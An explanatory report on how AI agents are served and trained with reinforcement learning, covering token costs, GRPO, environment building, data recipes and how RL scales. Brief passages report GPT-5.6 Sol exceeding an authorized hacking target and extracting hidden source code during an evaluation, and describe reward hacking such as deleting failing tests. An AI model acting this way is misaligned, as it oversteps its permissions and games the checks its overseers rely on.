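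METR's latest update included tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". With so few tasks of this kind, it is hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them. RL is also harder to apply to tasks that can't be scored automatically.

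Persistence helps an agent recover from errors, but the agent also needs to stop and tell the user when it cannot do a task as instructed. OpenAI gave its models hacking tasks that were difficult or impossible within the permitted limits, and ran the models without the safeguards used in its products. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

### Cost, delay and the design of the model

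Agent requests use 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chat, according to data NVIDIA cites from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The model rereads much of this text, because every request contains the full history of the run.

If an agent takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, the final history is 200,000 tokens long, but the requests contain 10.1 million tokens in total because each one resends the history so far. At GPT-6 Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, that would cost $101. Providers avoid most of this expense by caching, or storing the results of processing earlier text and reusing them. The total would then be $2 for new input, plus charges for using the cache and $50 per million tokens the model writes.

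A cache takes up memory for as long as the provider keeps it. With standard attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones, the cache holds a set of numbers for every token at every layer. A model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 two-byte numbers per token at each layer would need about 49 gigabytes for a history of 200,000 tokens. The memory available for caches therefore affects both speed and cost, as SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference* notes.

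This favors forms of attention that need less computation. Standard attention compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work per token grows with the length of the history. Some alternatives condense the history into a store of fixed size, but may lose details. Qwen3-Next combines one of these, Gated DeltaNet, with standard attention. In the single-turn test by Sinha and colleagues, it did better than larger models that use only standard attention. This is only weak evidence that the design helped, because the models also differed in other ways.

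Serving cost also favors sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. A dense model with one trillion parameters uses all of them, which takes about 2 trillion operations per token. A sparse model of the same size that uses 32 billion parameters per token needs about 64 billion operations, or about 3% as many. It still needs enough memory to hold all one trillion parameters, but many agents can share one copy of the model.

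The cost of running a model can soon exceed the cost of training it. Adding use to the earlier estimate of training compute gives

total compute ≈ 6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Using a model takes as much compute as training it once the model has processed three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on. The larger Olmo 3 model was pretrained on 5.5 trillion tokens, so it would reach that point at 16.5 trillion. Manus alone had processed 147 trillion tokens by December 2025, nearly nine times as many, although it used other companies' models and caching would have greatly reduced the compute needed for many of those tokens.

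A developer expecting heavy use therefore has reason to keep the model small and train it for longer, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. The same reasoning counts against very large dense models, and it makes an expensive large model such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a poor fit for long agent runs. Developers can still scale up pretraining, by using a sparse model or more training tokens, without increasing the compute needed per token at inference.

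A model that costs more per token can cost less per completed task. If one model costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 30% of the time, each success costs $3.33 on average. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time costs $2.86 per success, and it produces fewer failures that someone has to catch.

Speed matters more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot gains little from writing faster than its user can read, but Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that this limit doesn't apply when a model works in a loop. Each step must wait for the one before it, so delays add up over the run. OpenAI charges twice as much for a mode that runs Astra up to twice as fast. Hardware tests have changed accordingly. Artificial Analysis replays the work of real coding agents and counts how many agents a system can run at once per megawatt while meeting targets for speed and delay.

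Computing capacity alone is an increasingly poor measure of how much agent work the world's chips can do. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Jason Li uses chip sales and an index of how well chips run models to estimate that agentic inference capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

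## How are models trained to act as agents?

To train an agent with reinforcement learning (RL), developers repeat one cycle. They build an environment and write tasks for it, each with a checker, a program that scores the result. The model attempts each task several times, and the checker scores these attempts, called rollouts. Training then makes the model more likely to act as it did in the higher-scoring rollouts.

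### Making a task and its checker

Programmers have already produced a large stock of problems with known solutions, because a pull request that fixes a bug often includes tests for the fix. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, describe how the makers of SWE-rebench, a collection of Python tasks, put this stock to use. They start with 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories and proceed in three steps:

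1. They discard pull requests that nobody merged, that explain the problem poorly, or that add or change no tests.
2. A language model reads each repository's setup files and writes instructions for installing the program and running its tests.
3. Software runs the tests in a container (an isolated virtual workspace) before and after applying the human fix. At least one test must fail beforehand. Afterwards, all the failing tests must pass, and the tests that passed before must still pass.

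Only 21,336 tasks remain, less than 5% of the original number. An agent training on one gets the description and the broken code but not the fix, and the tests score its repair.

Developers can also plant bugs in working programs. SWE-smith, another collection, does this by, for example, asking a model to introduce a subtle error, deleting a loop, or undoing an old fix. It keeps a bug only if the bug makes at least one existing test fail. Kourabi and Patel think the leading labs combine both methods. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

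Training tasks also have to be solvable. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained command-line agents only on tasks that GPT-5 had solved at least once in 16 attempts. This filter removes tasks with broken checkers, but it also removes tasks that were too hard for GPT-5.

### One update with GRPO

A common way to turn scores into an update is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model attempts the same task several times, and GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's advantage:

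Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / sd(r)

- Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and rᵢ is its reward.
- mean(r) and sd(r) are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the bug in auth.ts and two succeed. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each success then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure has one of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of what the model wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers it for the other six.

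Rare outcomes count for more. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had succeeded, each success would have had an advantage of only +0.38, and the one failure −2.65. If every attempt in a group fails, the rewards are all the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

RL methods have long subtracted a baseline from the reward, which Zhang and colleagues explain makes the updates less noisy. Some earlier methods train a second model to estimate the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, so it doesn't need that model, but it requires several rollouts of every task.

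The update itself has a safety limit. For each token that the agent wrote, GRPO tries to increase the quantity

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

Here ρ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the agent wrote it, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, a common value, a token from a successful rollout stops contributing to the update once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token from a failed rollout stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. This prevents one lucky group of rollouts from changing the model too much. Tool results stay in the text as context, but standard GRPO does not train on them because the agent did not write them.

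Large training runs repeat this a huge number of times. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the RL run for a model called Beam lasted four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts, an average of about 40 per second.

### Problems that come with long rollouts

The same update works for a model that answers a mathematics problem in one go. It is harder to apply to agents, partly because their rollouts can differ greatly in length. Suppose eight machines each run one rollout, and seven finish in ten minutes but the eighth takes two hours. If training waits for the whole group, the machines are busy only about 20% of the time. If training skips the slow rollout, the model learns mostly from tasks it can finish quickly and gets little practice at the long tasks that people want agents for.

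Developers therefore often use asynchronous training, in which some machines keep producing rollouts while others update the model. This is faster, but the training data are out of date. A rollout may start under version 100 of the model and reach the trainer when the model is at version 164, a lag of 64 updates. *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports runs with lags of 2 and 8 updates on mathematics and 64 on tasks with tools.

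The usual correction is importance sampling, which weights each token by the ratio ρ so that the data count roughly as if the current model had produced them. If a token had a probability of 10% when the agent wrote it, its weight is 1.5 if the probability is now 15%, and 0.5 if it is now 5%.

The correction needs accurate probabilities, but the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains the model may compute slightly different probabilities from identical parameters. Shen and colleagues found that this second error fluctuates and that importance sampling does not remove it. When the two programs computed identical probabilities, training remained stable for 20,000 updates without any cap on ρ. It also ran 2.4 times as fast as synchronous training, in which generation and updating take turns. Both figures come from the method's developers.

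Long rollouts also make it difficult to tell which actions deserve credit. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If an agent finds the bug at step 5 but breaks an unrelated file at step 90, the rollout fails and the update makes both actions less likely. Useful actions should appear more often in successful rollouts, so these errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but those attempts take time and computing power. Rewarding intermediate steps would give the model more precise feedback, but a model can learn to collect each extra reward without finishing the task.

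A reward for the final result has the same weakness, because a checker tests something narrower than what its author wants. An agent that earns a reward whenever the tests pass could delete a failing test, or write code that returns the right answers only for the tested inputs. GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar when it extracted hidden source code during METR's evaluation. Developers can block the simplest tricks by keeping the tests where the agent cannot edit them. Writing tests that only a proper repair will pass is much harder, and a model that makes millions of attempts is likely to find some of the gaps.

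### MiniMax's Forge

MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, has described two versions of its system for training agents at scale. MiniMax's *Forge* describes the main difficulty as a trade-off between speed, stability and flexibility. For example, waiting for slow rollouts keeps training stable but leaves machines idle. Flexibility means being able to train a model in many different harnesses, including ones whose code the training system cannot inspect. While building its M2.5 model, MiniMax used the first version with more than 100,000 harnesses and environments, and with contexts of up to 200,000 tokens.

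*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) names two of the techniques in that first version. One is windowed FIFO ("first in, first out"), a compromise between waiting for slow rollouts, which holds up training, and ignoring them, which lets fast ones crowd them out. The system queues rollouts in the order they started, and the trainer may take any finished rollout within a fixed distance of the front. If that distance is 1,000 and the first rollout is still running, the trainer can use the other 999 but must then wait for the first.

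The other technique, prefix-tree merging, lets the trainer process text shared by several rollouts only once. Rollouts of the same task share at least their opening instructions. If eight rollouts share their first 20,000 tokens, the trainer processes 20,000 tokens for that part instead of 160,000. *The Impossible Triangle* (2026), a blog post about Forge, reports a 40-fold speedup from this technique. The speedup depends on how much text the rollouts share, so it may be much smaller in other systems.

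The second version is much larger. MiniMax's *Forge V2.0* (2026) describes RL on MiniMax M4 with a context of 1 million tokens, using a cluster of 10,000 accelerators (AI chips). M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters and uses 66 billion of them for each token. At two bytes per parameter, one copy would take up about 5.5 terabytes, and the machines that generate rollouts need the new version every time the trainer updates the model.

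Hardware failures are routine in large training clusters. If each accelerator failed once every five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 would lose five or six a day. The environments can also fail, and MiniMax reports running them in on the order of a million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). The company designed its system so that one failed machine or sandbox no longer interrupts training.

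M4's design also reduces the memory and time needed to generate rollouts. A new form of attention cuts the cache needed per token to a quarter of the previous version's and makes generating tokens eight times as fast. Most of the cache is stored on ordinary solid-state drives, which leaves more of the accelerators' scarce fast memory free. These improvements help users too, but they matter especially for RL because the model has to generate every rollout before learning from it.

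MiniMax updates its model with its own algorithm, CISPO, which limits a token's weight but keeps the token in the update, whereas GRPO's limit can remove the token's influence altogether. The company trained separate specialist models in 28 domains and then merged them into one. Training specialists has become a common intermediate step. Lambert describes a method, which DeepSeek V4 also uses, where a single student model produces its own outputs and learns from specialist teachers.

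MiniMax calls RL the core engine behind M4's gains, but the company is describing its own work and doesn't isolate the effect of RL. M4 is also about 12 times the size of M2, and MiniMax says larger models can solve more complex problems.

### Where environments come from and what they cost

Most RL tasks have to be made from scratch, whereas pretraining could draw on text already on the internet. An industry has grown up to make these tasks. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Almost all were young startups with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three customers.

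Some of these companies hire programmers to copy the interface of a website such as DoorDash, so that an agent can practise ordering food without placing real orders. A copy often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI bought hundreds of them to develop ChatGPT agent. At that price, 300 copies would have cost about $6 million. The price covers unlimited use, so OpenAI can train later models on the same copies.

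Other environments imitate workplace software such as Slack, Gmail or Salesforce. Each contains the program and a layer that turns the model's tool calls into actions. When the model requests a click at certain coordinates, this layer performs the click and returns the new screen. Developers can combine several programs to make a task more realistic. For example, a simulated colleague might ask for a change over Slack while the agent is still writing the code.

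Programmers can build such an environment, but they may not know what good work in another profession looks like, so AI companies hire doctors, lawyers and finance specialists to design tasks, write model solutions and decide how to score the results. When no program can check the work, these experts may write a rubric, which is a list of criteria that a person or a model uses to score it.

Coding environments are in the greatest demand. Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired defunct startups just for their private code, which can supply tasks that no competitor has. They also believe Anthropic worked with more than a dozen environment companies, perhaps to push down prices through competition, while OpenAI used fewer suppliers but spent more on data overall. The AI companies do not publish their contracts, so these are analysts' estimates.

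By December 2026, large RL runs used about one million environments, according to Lambert. At $20,000 each, these would cost $20 billion, so most must be far cheaper than a copied website. Automatic methods like the one behind SWE-rebench can produce a new coding task for little more than the cost of running a model and some tests. Counts of environments are hard to compare between companies because one environment may be an imitation of a whole website and another may be a container with a single bug.

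### Which training data work best

Leading labs reveal little about how they choose training tasks. The most detailed public evidence comes from the OpenThoughts-Agent project. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 controlled experiments from the project, most of them on supervised fine-tuning. In a typical experiment, a stronger "teacher" model attempted a set of tasks, and the team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 records of the teacher's attempts.

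The choice of tasks mattered most. The team compared 95 ways of obtaining tasks. A model trained on SWE-smith's planted bugs solved 32% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on the worst source solved none. SWE-smith was the best source for fixing code, but not for other command-line work. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, the model trained on SWE-smith scored 6.4%, while one trained on questions from SuperUser, a computer help forum, scored 10.9%. Mixing the best four sources gave more balanced results than using the top one alone.

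A stronger teacher did not always produce better students. GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of five candidate teachers on the team's benchmarks, but its students averaged 11.9%, compared with 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7. The team also got better results when it discarded records with fewer than five turns. A very capable agent may solve tasks too directly to show a small model how to explore or recover from mistakes. This could explain both findings, but the experiments did not test it.

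Adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped improving scores after about 32,000 examples. Scores continued to rise when the team had a model rewrite 997 questions about the Tezos blockchain into more than 21,000 versions. In the smaller experiments, with 10,000 examples, such rewriting had made no reliable difference. Rewriting seems to have become useful only when the team ran short of distinct tasks.

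After training on 100,000 examples, the final 32-billion-parameter model averaged 44.8% across seven agent benchmarks, compared with 22.8% for Qwen3-32B before this training. Nemotron-Terminal-32B, the best earlier model with open training data, averaged 40.9% after training on 264,000 examples. However, the new model scored lower than Nemotron-Terminal-32B on a benchmark of work with medical records, at 47.8% compared with 62.6%.

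Raoof and colleagues then tried RL on the smaller model, with a close relative of GRPO. These were the results of the best run and its comparisons:

| Further training of Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench Verified (100 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| RL only | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Fine-tuning only | 23.7% | 6.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then RL | 35.7% | 13.5% |

RL helped a great deal after fine-tuning but hardly at all without it. Shrivastava and colleagues' RL runs did raise the same model's score from 34% to 55% without prior fine-tuning on agent records, but on tasks similar to the training tasks, a third of which the model could already do. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its score rose only from 1.6% to 2.7%. Fine-tuning may therefore be needed mainly where the model starts with almost no successes to learn from.

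The best RL tasks were also much simpler than the benchmarks. They were short programming exercises with solutions of about 20 lines, and did not require the agent to search through a repository. Even so, after training on them, the agent worked on larger problems by exploring briefly, making a change and submitting it, whereas before it had often looped between thinking and searching. Average scores differed by up to 7.6 points across the eight task sources compared, well above the roughly two-point difference between repeated runs.

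The team did RL only at the 8-billion-parameter scale and started all its experiments from Qwen3 models. The results therefore provide a lot of evidence about the value of good tasks, but they cannot show how much of the final score came from pretraining.

### Agent records in earlier stages

Kourabi and Patel report that developers save rollouts, the records of agents at work, made for one update and reuse them in other stages of training, including mid-training. OpenAI pools data from its various training programs in this way.

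A team at Alibaba did the same with agent runs it had previously discarded. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes a mid-training mix of these runs, which varied in quality, with web pages, Wikipedia and records of tool calls. The team then fine-tuned the resulting model with three different recipes to test whether it was a good starting point for each. RL can waste failed attempts when there are no successes to compare them with, but a model can still learn from them through next-token training. For example, a failed search still shows how to write a query and what kind of page comes back.

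Developers can produce such records without working tools. Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025) describes how the company collected more than 3,000 real tools and had models invent over 20,000 more. One model then acted as the user, one acted as the agent, and one simulated the tools' responses. Another model judged the runs against a rubric, and Moonshot kept only the successful ones for supervised fine-tuning. Simulated tools are cheap and can cover almost any subject, but they may behave differently from real ones. Moonshot also used real sandboxes for coding, where such differences would matter a great deal. Kourabi and Patel say its systems can run more than 10,000 of these sandboxes at once, and they believe purchased environments contributed heavily to the later Kimi K2 Thinking.

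### ECHO and learning from tool results

Agent records can bring RL data into next-token training. ECHO does the reverse and brings next-token training into RL. Its authors, at Microsoft Research, noticed that GRPO makes little use of failed rollouts, even though these are full of error messages, file listings and test results. In their experiments with Qwen3-8B, often fewer than 15% of rollouts succeeded. ECHO trains the model to predict what the command line will return, while GRPO trains it to choose good commands:

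L = L(GRPO) + λ × L(env)

- L is the total loss, which training reduces.
- L(GRPO) is the loss from the reward-based update described above.
- L(env) is the same calculation as pretraining loss, applied to the command line's output.
- λ sets the weight of the prediction task. Shrivastava and colleagues used 0.05.

ECHO needs no extra rollouts. The model already processes the tool results as context, so the trainer has the probabilities it needs and only has to include them in the loss.

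On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Qwen3-14B scored 10.8% with ECHO and 5.2% with GRPO alone, while Qwen3-8B scored 5.2% and 2.7%. ECHO roughly doubled both scores, but the number of successes was small. Each model attempted each of the 89 tasks five times, and the smaller model succeeded 23 times with ECHO and 12 times with GRPO alone. A version of Qwen3-8B first trained on 15,000 records of a stronger agent succeeded 35 times with ECHO and 34 times without it. ECHO helped this version more clearly on the team's own tests, where its score on tasks like those used in training rose from 64% to 73%.

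The models learned to predict command-line output. On records from a different, stronger agent, ECHO cut Qwen3-14B's average loss from 0.24 to 0.07 for familiar kinds of task, and from 0.39 to 0.31 for one less familiar set. GRPO alone made the agents more successful but barely changed these losses, so an agent can get better at its tasks without getting better at predicting its environment.

The weight λ has to stay small. At 0.2, some runs collapsed, and the agent learned to issue commands that had predictable output but didn't help with the task. It was exploiting the formula, just as an agent might exploit a faulty checker.

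The team also continued training its best small model for 100 steps on the prediction task alone, with no rewards. The model's success rate rose by up to 10 points, from about 11%, on a set of Python scripting tasks, but fell by 3.9 points on a set of broader command-line tasks. The team had to discard rollouts with malformed commands to get the gain. Because the model had already been trained with rewards, this does not show that prediction can replace them from the start.

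These findings seem to conflict with the mid-training experiments by Singhal and colleagues, in which training on tool results lowered later scores. ECHO trains a model to predict the results of its own latest actions, giving this objective a low weight and combining it with a reward. The mid-trained model learned from records of other agents, before any RL. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters.

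Both kinds of experiment make pretraining and RL harder to tell apart. Lambert notes that mid-training now overlaps strongly with supervised fine-tuning, and that it is unclear whether anyone still has a base model with almost no training in step-by-step reasoning. If a company puts the best rollouts from one model's RL into the mid-training of the next, the new model will probably be a better agent before its own RL begins. Researchers comparing the two starting points would credit the gain to better pretraining, although the data came from RL. To separate the two contributions, they need to know how much agent data each model was trained on before RL, and most companies do not publish this.

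## How far can reinforcement learning improve an unchanged base model?

Researchers can measure what RL contributes by keeping the base model fixed and adding only more RL. In the largest public experiments of this kind, performance rose along an S-shaped curve and levelled off at a level that depended partly on the training method. More RL can therefore improve the same base model a great deal, but with diminishing returns. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argued in 2025 that further gains from RL would soon cost too much. Agents kept improving quickly in 2026, but developers changed many things besides the amount of RL, so nobody has properly tested his claim.

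### The case for RL as the main source of gains

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that models trained to imitate people are running out of things to learn. Developers have used, or soon will use, most of the text that could improve a strong model, and no text contains discoveries that people haven't made yet. An agent that learns from the results of its actions produces its own data, which can get harder as the agent improves. They expect such experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data".

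AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 formal proofs, which people had taken years to write, and generated 100 million more using a proof checker.

Silver and Sutton also want rewards to come from measured results instead of human opinions. If a person scores a plan before anyone has tried it, the agent cannot learn a strategy that the person does not recognize as good. A health assistant could earn its reward from changes in a user's resting heart rate, and a language tutor from exam results. They also want agents to keep learning for months or years, whereas today's models typically stop learning at release.

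This is a forecast. The best evidence for it comes from games and formal mathematics, where a program can check every result, and even there AlphaProof needed human proofs to get started.

Patel and Kourabi (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, credit RL with the rapid progress of reasoning models on real software tasks. They point out that AI companies were still spending little on it compared with pretraining, which left plenty of room to spend more. They expected RL to spread beyond mathematics and code, because a model can score other work against a rubric, and better models make better judges. A company can also keep training a model with RL after releasing it, and can generate rollouts on chips that would otherwise sit idle when customer demand is low.

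Patel and Kourabi also describe drawbacks of RL. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 question-and-answer pairs in one stage of RL, but finding them took a lot of computing power because each question had to be new to the model and difficult without being impossible. Patel and Kourabi also report that OpenAI's o3 made things up more often than earlier models. They attribute this to RL rewarding correct answers without penalizing the faulty reasoning that sometimes led to them.

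In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that events had confirmed their argument, citing OpenAI's progress on what they believe was a single base model. They added that Anthropic, xAI and Google had gained significantly from more pretraining, so their position is compatible with continuing to scale both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

Developers describe steady returns from RL. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the RL for its MAI-Thinking-1 model to produce "sustained log-linear climbs" over many thousands of steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also described RL as scaling log-linearly, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Systems Mind the Gap*. In a log-linear trend, every tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points to a model's score. A company that has spent little on RL can therefore improve its model with relatively little extra training, but each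 further gain of the same size takes ten times as much training as the one before.

### ScaleRL and its curve

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to test whether developers can predict the results of RL as they predict pretraining loss. Most runs started from a model with 8 billion parameters that the team had fine-tuned on worked solutions. The team then trained it with RL on about 53,000 mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. In the standard setup, each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 problems. Every 100 updates, the team measured the model's success rate on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

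The results followed this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)ᴮ)

- R(C) is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute.
- R₀ is the success rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute.
- Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply performance rises.

Suppose a model starts at R₀ = 0.2 and has a ceiling of A = 0.6, with B = 1. At Cmid, performance is 0.2 + 0.4/2, or 0.40. Ten times as much compute gives 0.2 + 0.4/1.1, or 0.56, and a hundred times as much gives 0.2 + 0.4/1.01, or 0.596. The first tenfold increase adds 16 percentage points and the second only about 3. If B were 2, the model would reach 0.596 at ten times Cmid instead of a hundred, but its ceiling would still be 0.6.

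The middle of this curve looks almost straight when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale, so the log-linear gains that companies report are compatible with a ceiling that their runs have not yet reached.

The team fitted the curve to the first half of its longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, excluding the earliest stage. The curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and performance levelled off near 0.65. A power law, the type of formula used for pretraining loss, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. In three repeats of a shorter run, the fitted ceiling varied by at most 0.015, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

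The ceiling applies to one model and one set of problems. Additional compute was used for more passes through the same problems, so the experiments do not rule out further gains from new problems. The experiments also tested single answers to mathematics and programming problems, and Khatri and colleagues leave RL for agents to future work.

### What raises the ceiling

The team changed one part of the training method at a time. Some changes raised the level at which performance plateaued, while others mainly affected how fast performance approached that level.

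| Change | Ceiling (A) | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| CISPO or GSPO in place of DAPO, a variant of GRPO | Much higher | CISPO somewhat faster in the final method |
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | Up from 0.52 to 0.61 | No gain |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
| Larger batches of problems per update | Higher | Slower at first |
| Leaving out problems that every attempt solved or failed | Higher | Not reported separately |
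| Generating rollouts continuously during training | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of scaling the advantages | About the same | About the same |
| 8 to 32 attempts per problem, with the total fixed | Unchanged | Unchanged |

CISPO is the MiniMax algorithm described earlier. GSPO compares the probabilities of whole answers instead of single tokens. The gain from more precise arithmetic fits earlier evidence that mismatched probabilities can destabilize RL. A larger base model also had a much higher performance ceiling.

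The team combined its best choices into a method called ScaleRL, then reversed them one at a time, using 16,000 GPU-hours for each test. Most of these versions had nearly the same ceiling and differed mainly in speed. Going back to DAPO, for example, lowered B (speed) from 2.01 to 1.77 but hardly changed A (the ceiling). The precision fix had been important in the original method, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in ScaleRL.

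These results suggest that some of the low ceilings came from unstable training. A company whose RL run stops improving may have reached the limit of its method before the limit of its base model. Small batches and short attempts performed better at first but worse later, so a developer who chooses a method after a brief run might pick the one with the lower ceiling.

### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

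ScaleRL measured how much RL could improve one small model. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were much more capable, but the company published little about their training. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), estimated the returns to RL for these models from the charts OpenAI presented at their launch.

Ord began with the two charts of o1's AIME score, which rises with RL compute in one and with inference compute in the other. OpenAI had removed the compute figures, but the markings implied that both scales covered a hundredfold range, and a later version confirmed this. He then checked his reading against a chart from the launch of o3, which used a different version of AIME.

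| Type of compute | Increase | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, o1 | 100-fold | About 20% to 80% |
| RL, o1 | 100-fold | About 33% to 66% |
| RL, o1 and o3 together | 10,000-fold | About 26% to 88% |

The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 30 points for inference and about 16 for RL. Going from 20% to 80% therefore takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, or nearly four in RL compute. Ord concludes that RL compute must rise about 10,000-fold to match a hundredfold rise in inference compute. Without rounding, his readings give about 4,000-fold from the first chart and 7,500-fold from the second.

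To match the gain from an increase in inference, RL generally has to increase by the square of that amount. Ten times as much RL improves a model about as much as letting it use three times as many tokens when it runs. Ord found the same threefold difference between o1 and o3, and again between o3 and GPT-5.

Early increases in RL added little to total training compute because companies started with so little of it. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, an increase of only 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute had reached the level of its pretraining compute in July 2025.

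Ord then estimates how much RL it would take to match the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Up to GPT-4, each jump took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Earlier research suggests that a similar gain would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. By his rule, getting it from RL would take a million times as much RL compute. For a model like Grok 4, which was trained in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs, that would mean a million data centres of that size. He expected 10 or 100 times as much RL to bring one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which further gains would take far more compute.

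The data is the weakest part of this argument. In *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI objects that Ord read slopes from a handful of points on charts without full labels. The slope also depends on the training method. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though these experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was still a small part of training costs, and has probably improved it since.

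Comparisons between released models are even harder to interpret, because a new model may have a different base, better training tasks or different test settings as well as more RL. Ord noted that he would expect the threefold gap if GPT-5 had used ten times as much RL compute as o3, but he had no figure for GPT-5's RL compute, so this comparison can't independently confirm his rule.

Ord's exchange rate also applies only to tasks that a model can already do by thinking for longer. One participant in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), an online discussion of his essay, argued that RL is meant to raise the level at which extra thinking stops helping. On this view, the original Grok 4 base model might never match the finished product, however much extra inference it used. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but maintained that most of RL's benefit comes from that longer reasoning,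 so customers still pay for the extra tokens.

### How much a model can learn from one rollout

*The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Ord, 2025) offers a possible reason for the poor returns. Pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, while RL on tasks graded pass or fail gives it one result at the end of a rollout.

He measures the difference in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but a well-trained model can already guess much of the text, so late in pretraining each token offers about 3. For a pass-or-fail reward, the information per rollout is at most

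H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

where p is the model's chance of success. H is 1 bit when p is 50% and only 0.08 bits when p is 99%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore offers at most 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than late pretraining. If the rollout takes a million tokens, as a long agent task might, the gap grows to about 3 million. The formula also means that RL has least to learn from just where agents need to improve from 99% reliability to 99.9%.

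Ord acknowledges that these are upper limits and that a model may learn less than is available. Partial rewards can provide more than one bit. Some information is also more useful than the rest, as a coding agent gains more from knowing whether a repair worked than from knowing the exact wording of a hasty online comment. He guesses that RL produces deep but narrow skills, while pretraining improves a model at thousands of things nobody was aiming for.

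*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author calls speculative, argues that the information RL provides is more valuable because the reward concerns only task completion, while most of what pretraining teaches about a text has little to do with it. As evidence, the essay compares RL with fine-tuning a model on its own successful rollouts. Fine-tuning gives the model a signal at every token, so it should do better if only the number of bits mattered, but in practice it does worse. However, RL also learns from failed rollouts, which could explain some of the difference.

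The essay supports Ord's view that a few bits of information can change a model only to a limited extent. RL can improve a skill the model already has in rough form, but it could not teach a model language from scratch. This fits the OpenThoughts-Agent results, in which RL greatly improved a small model after fine-tuning but barely helped without it.

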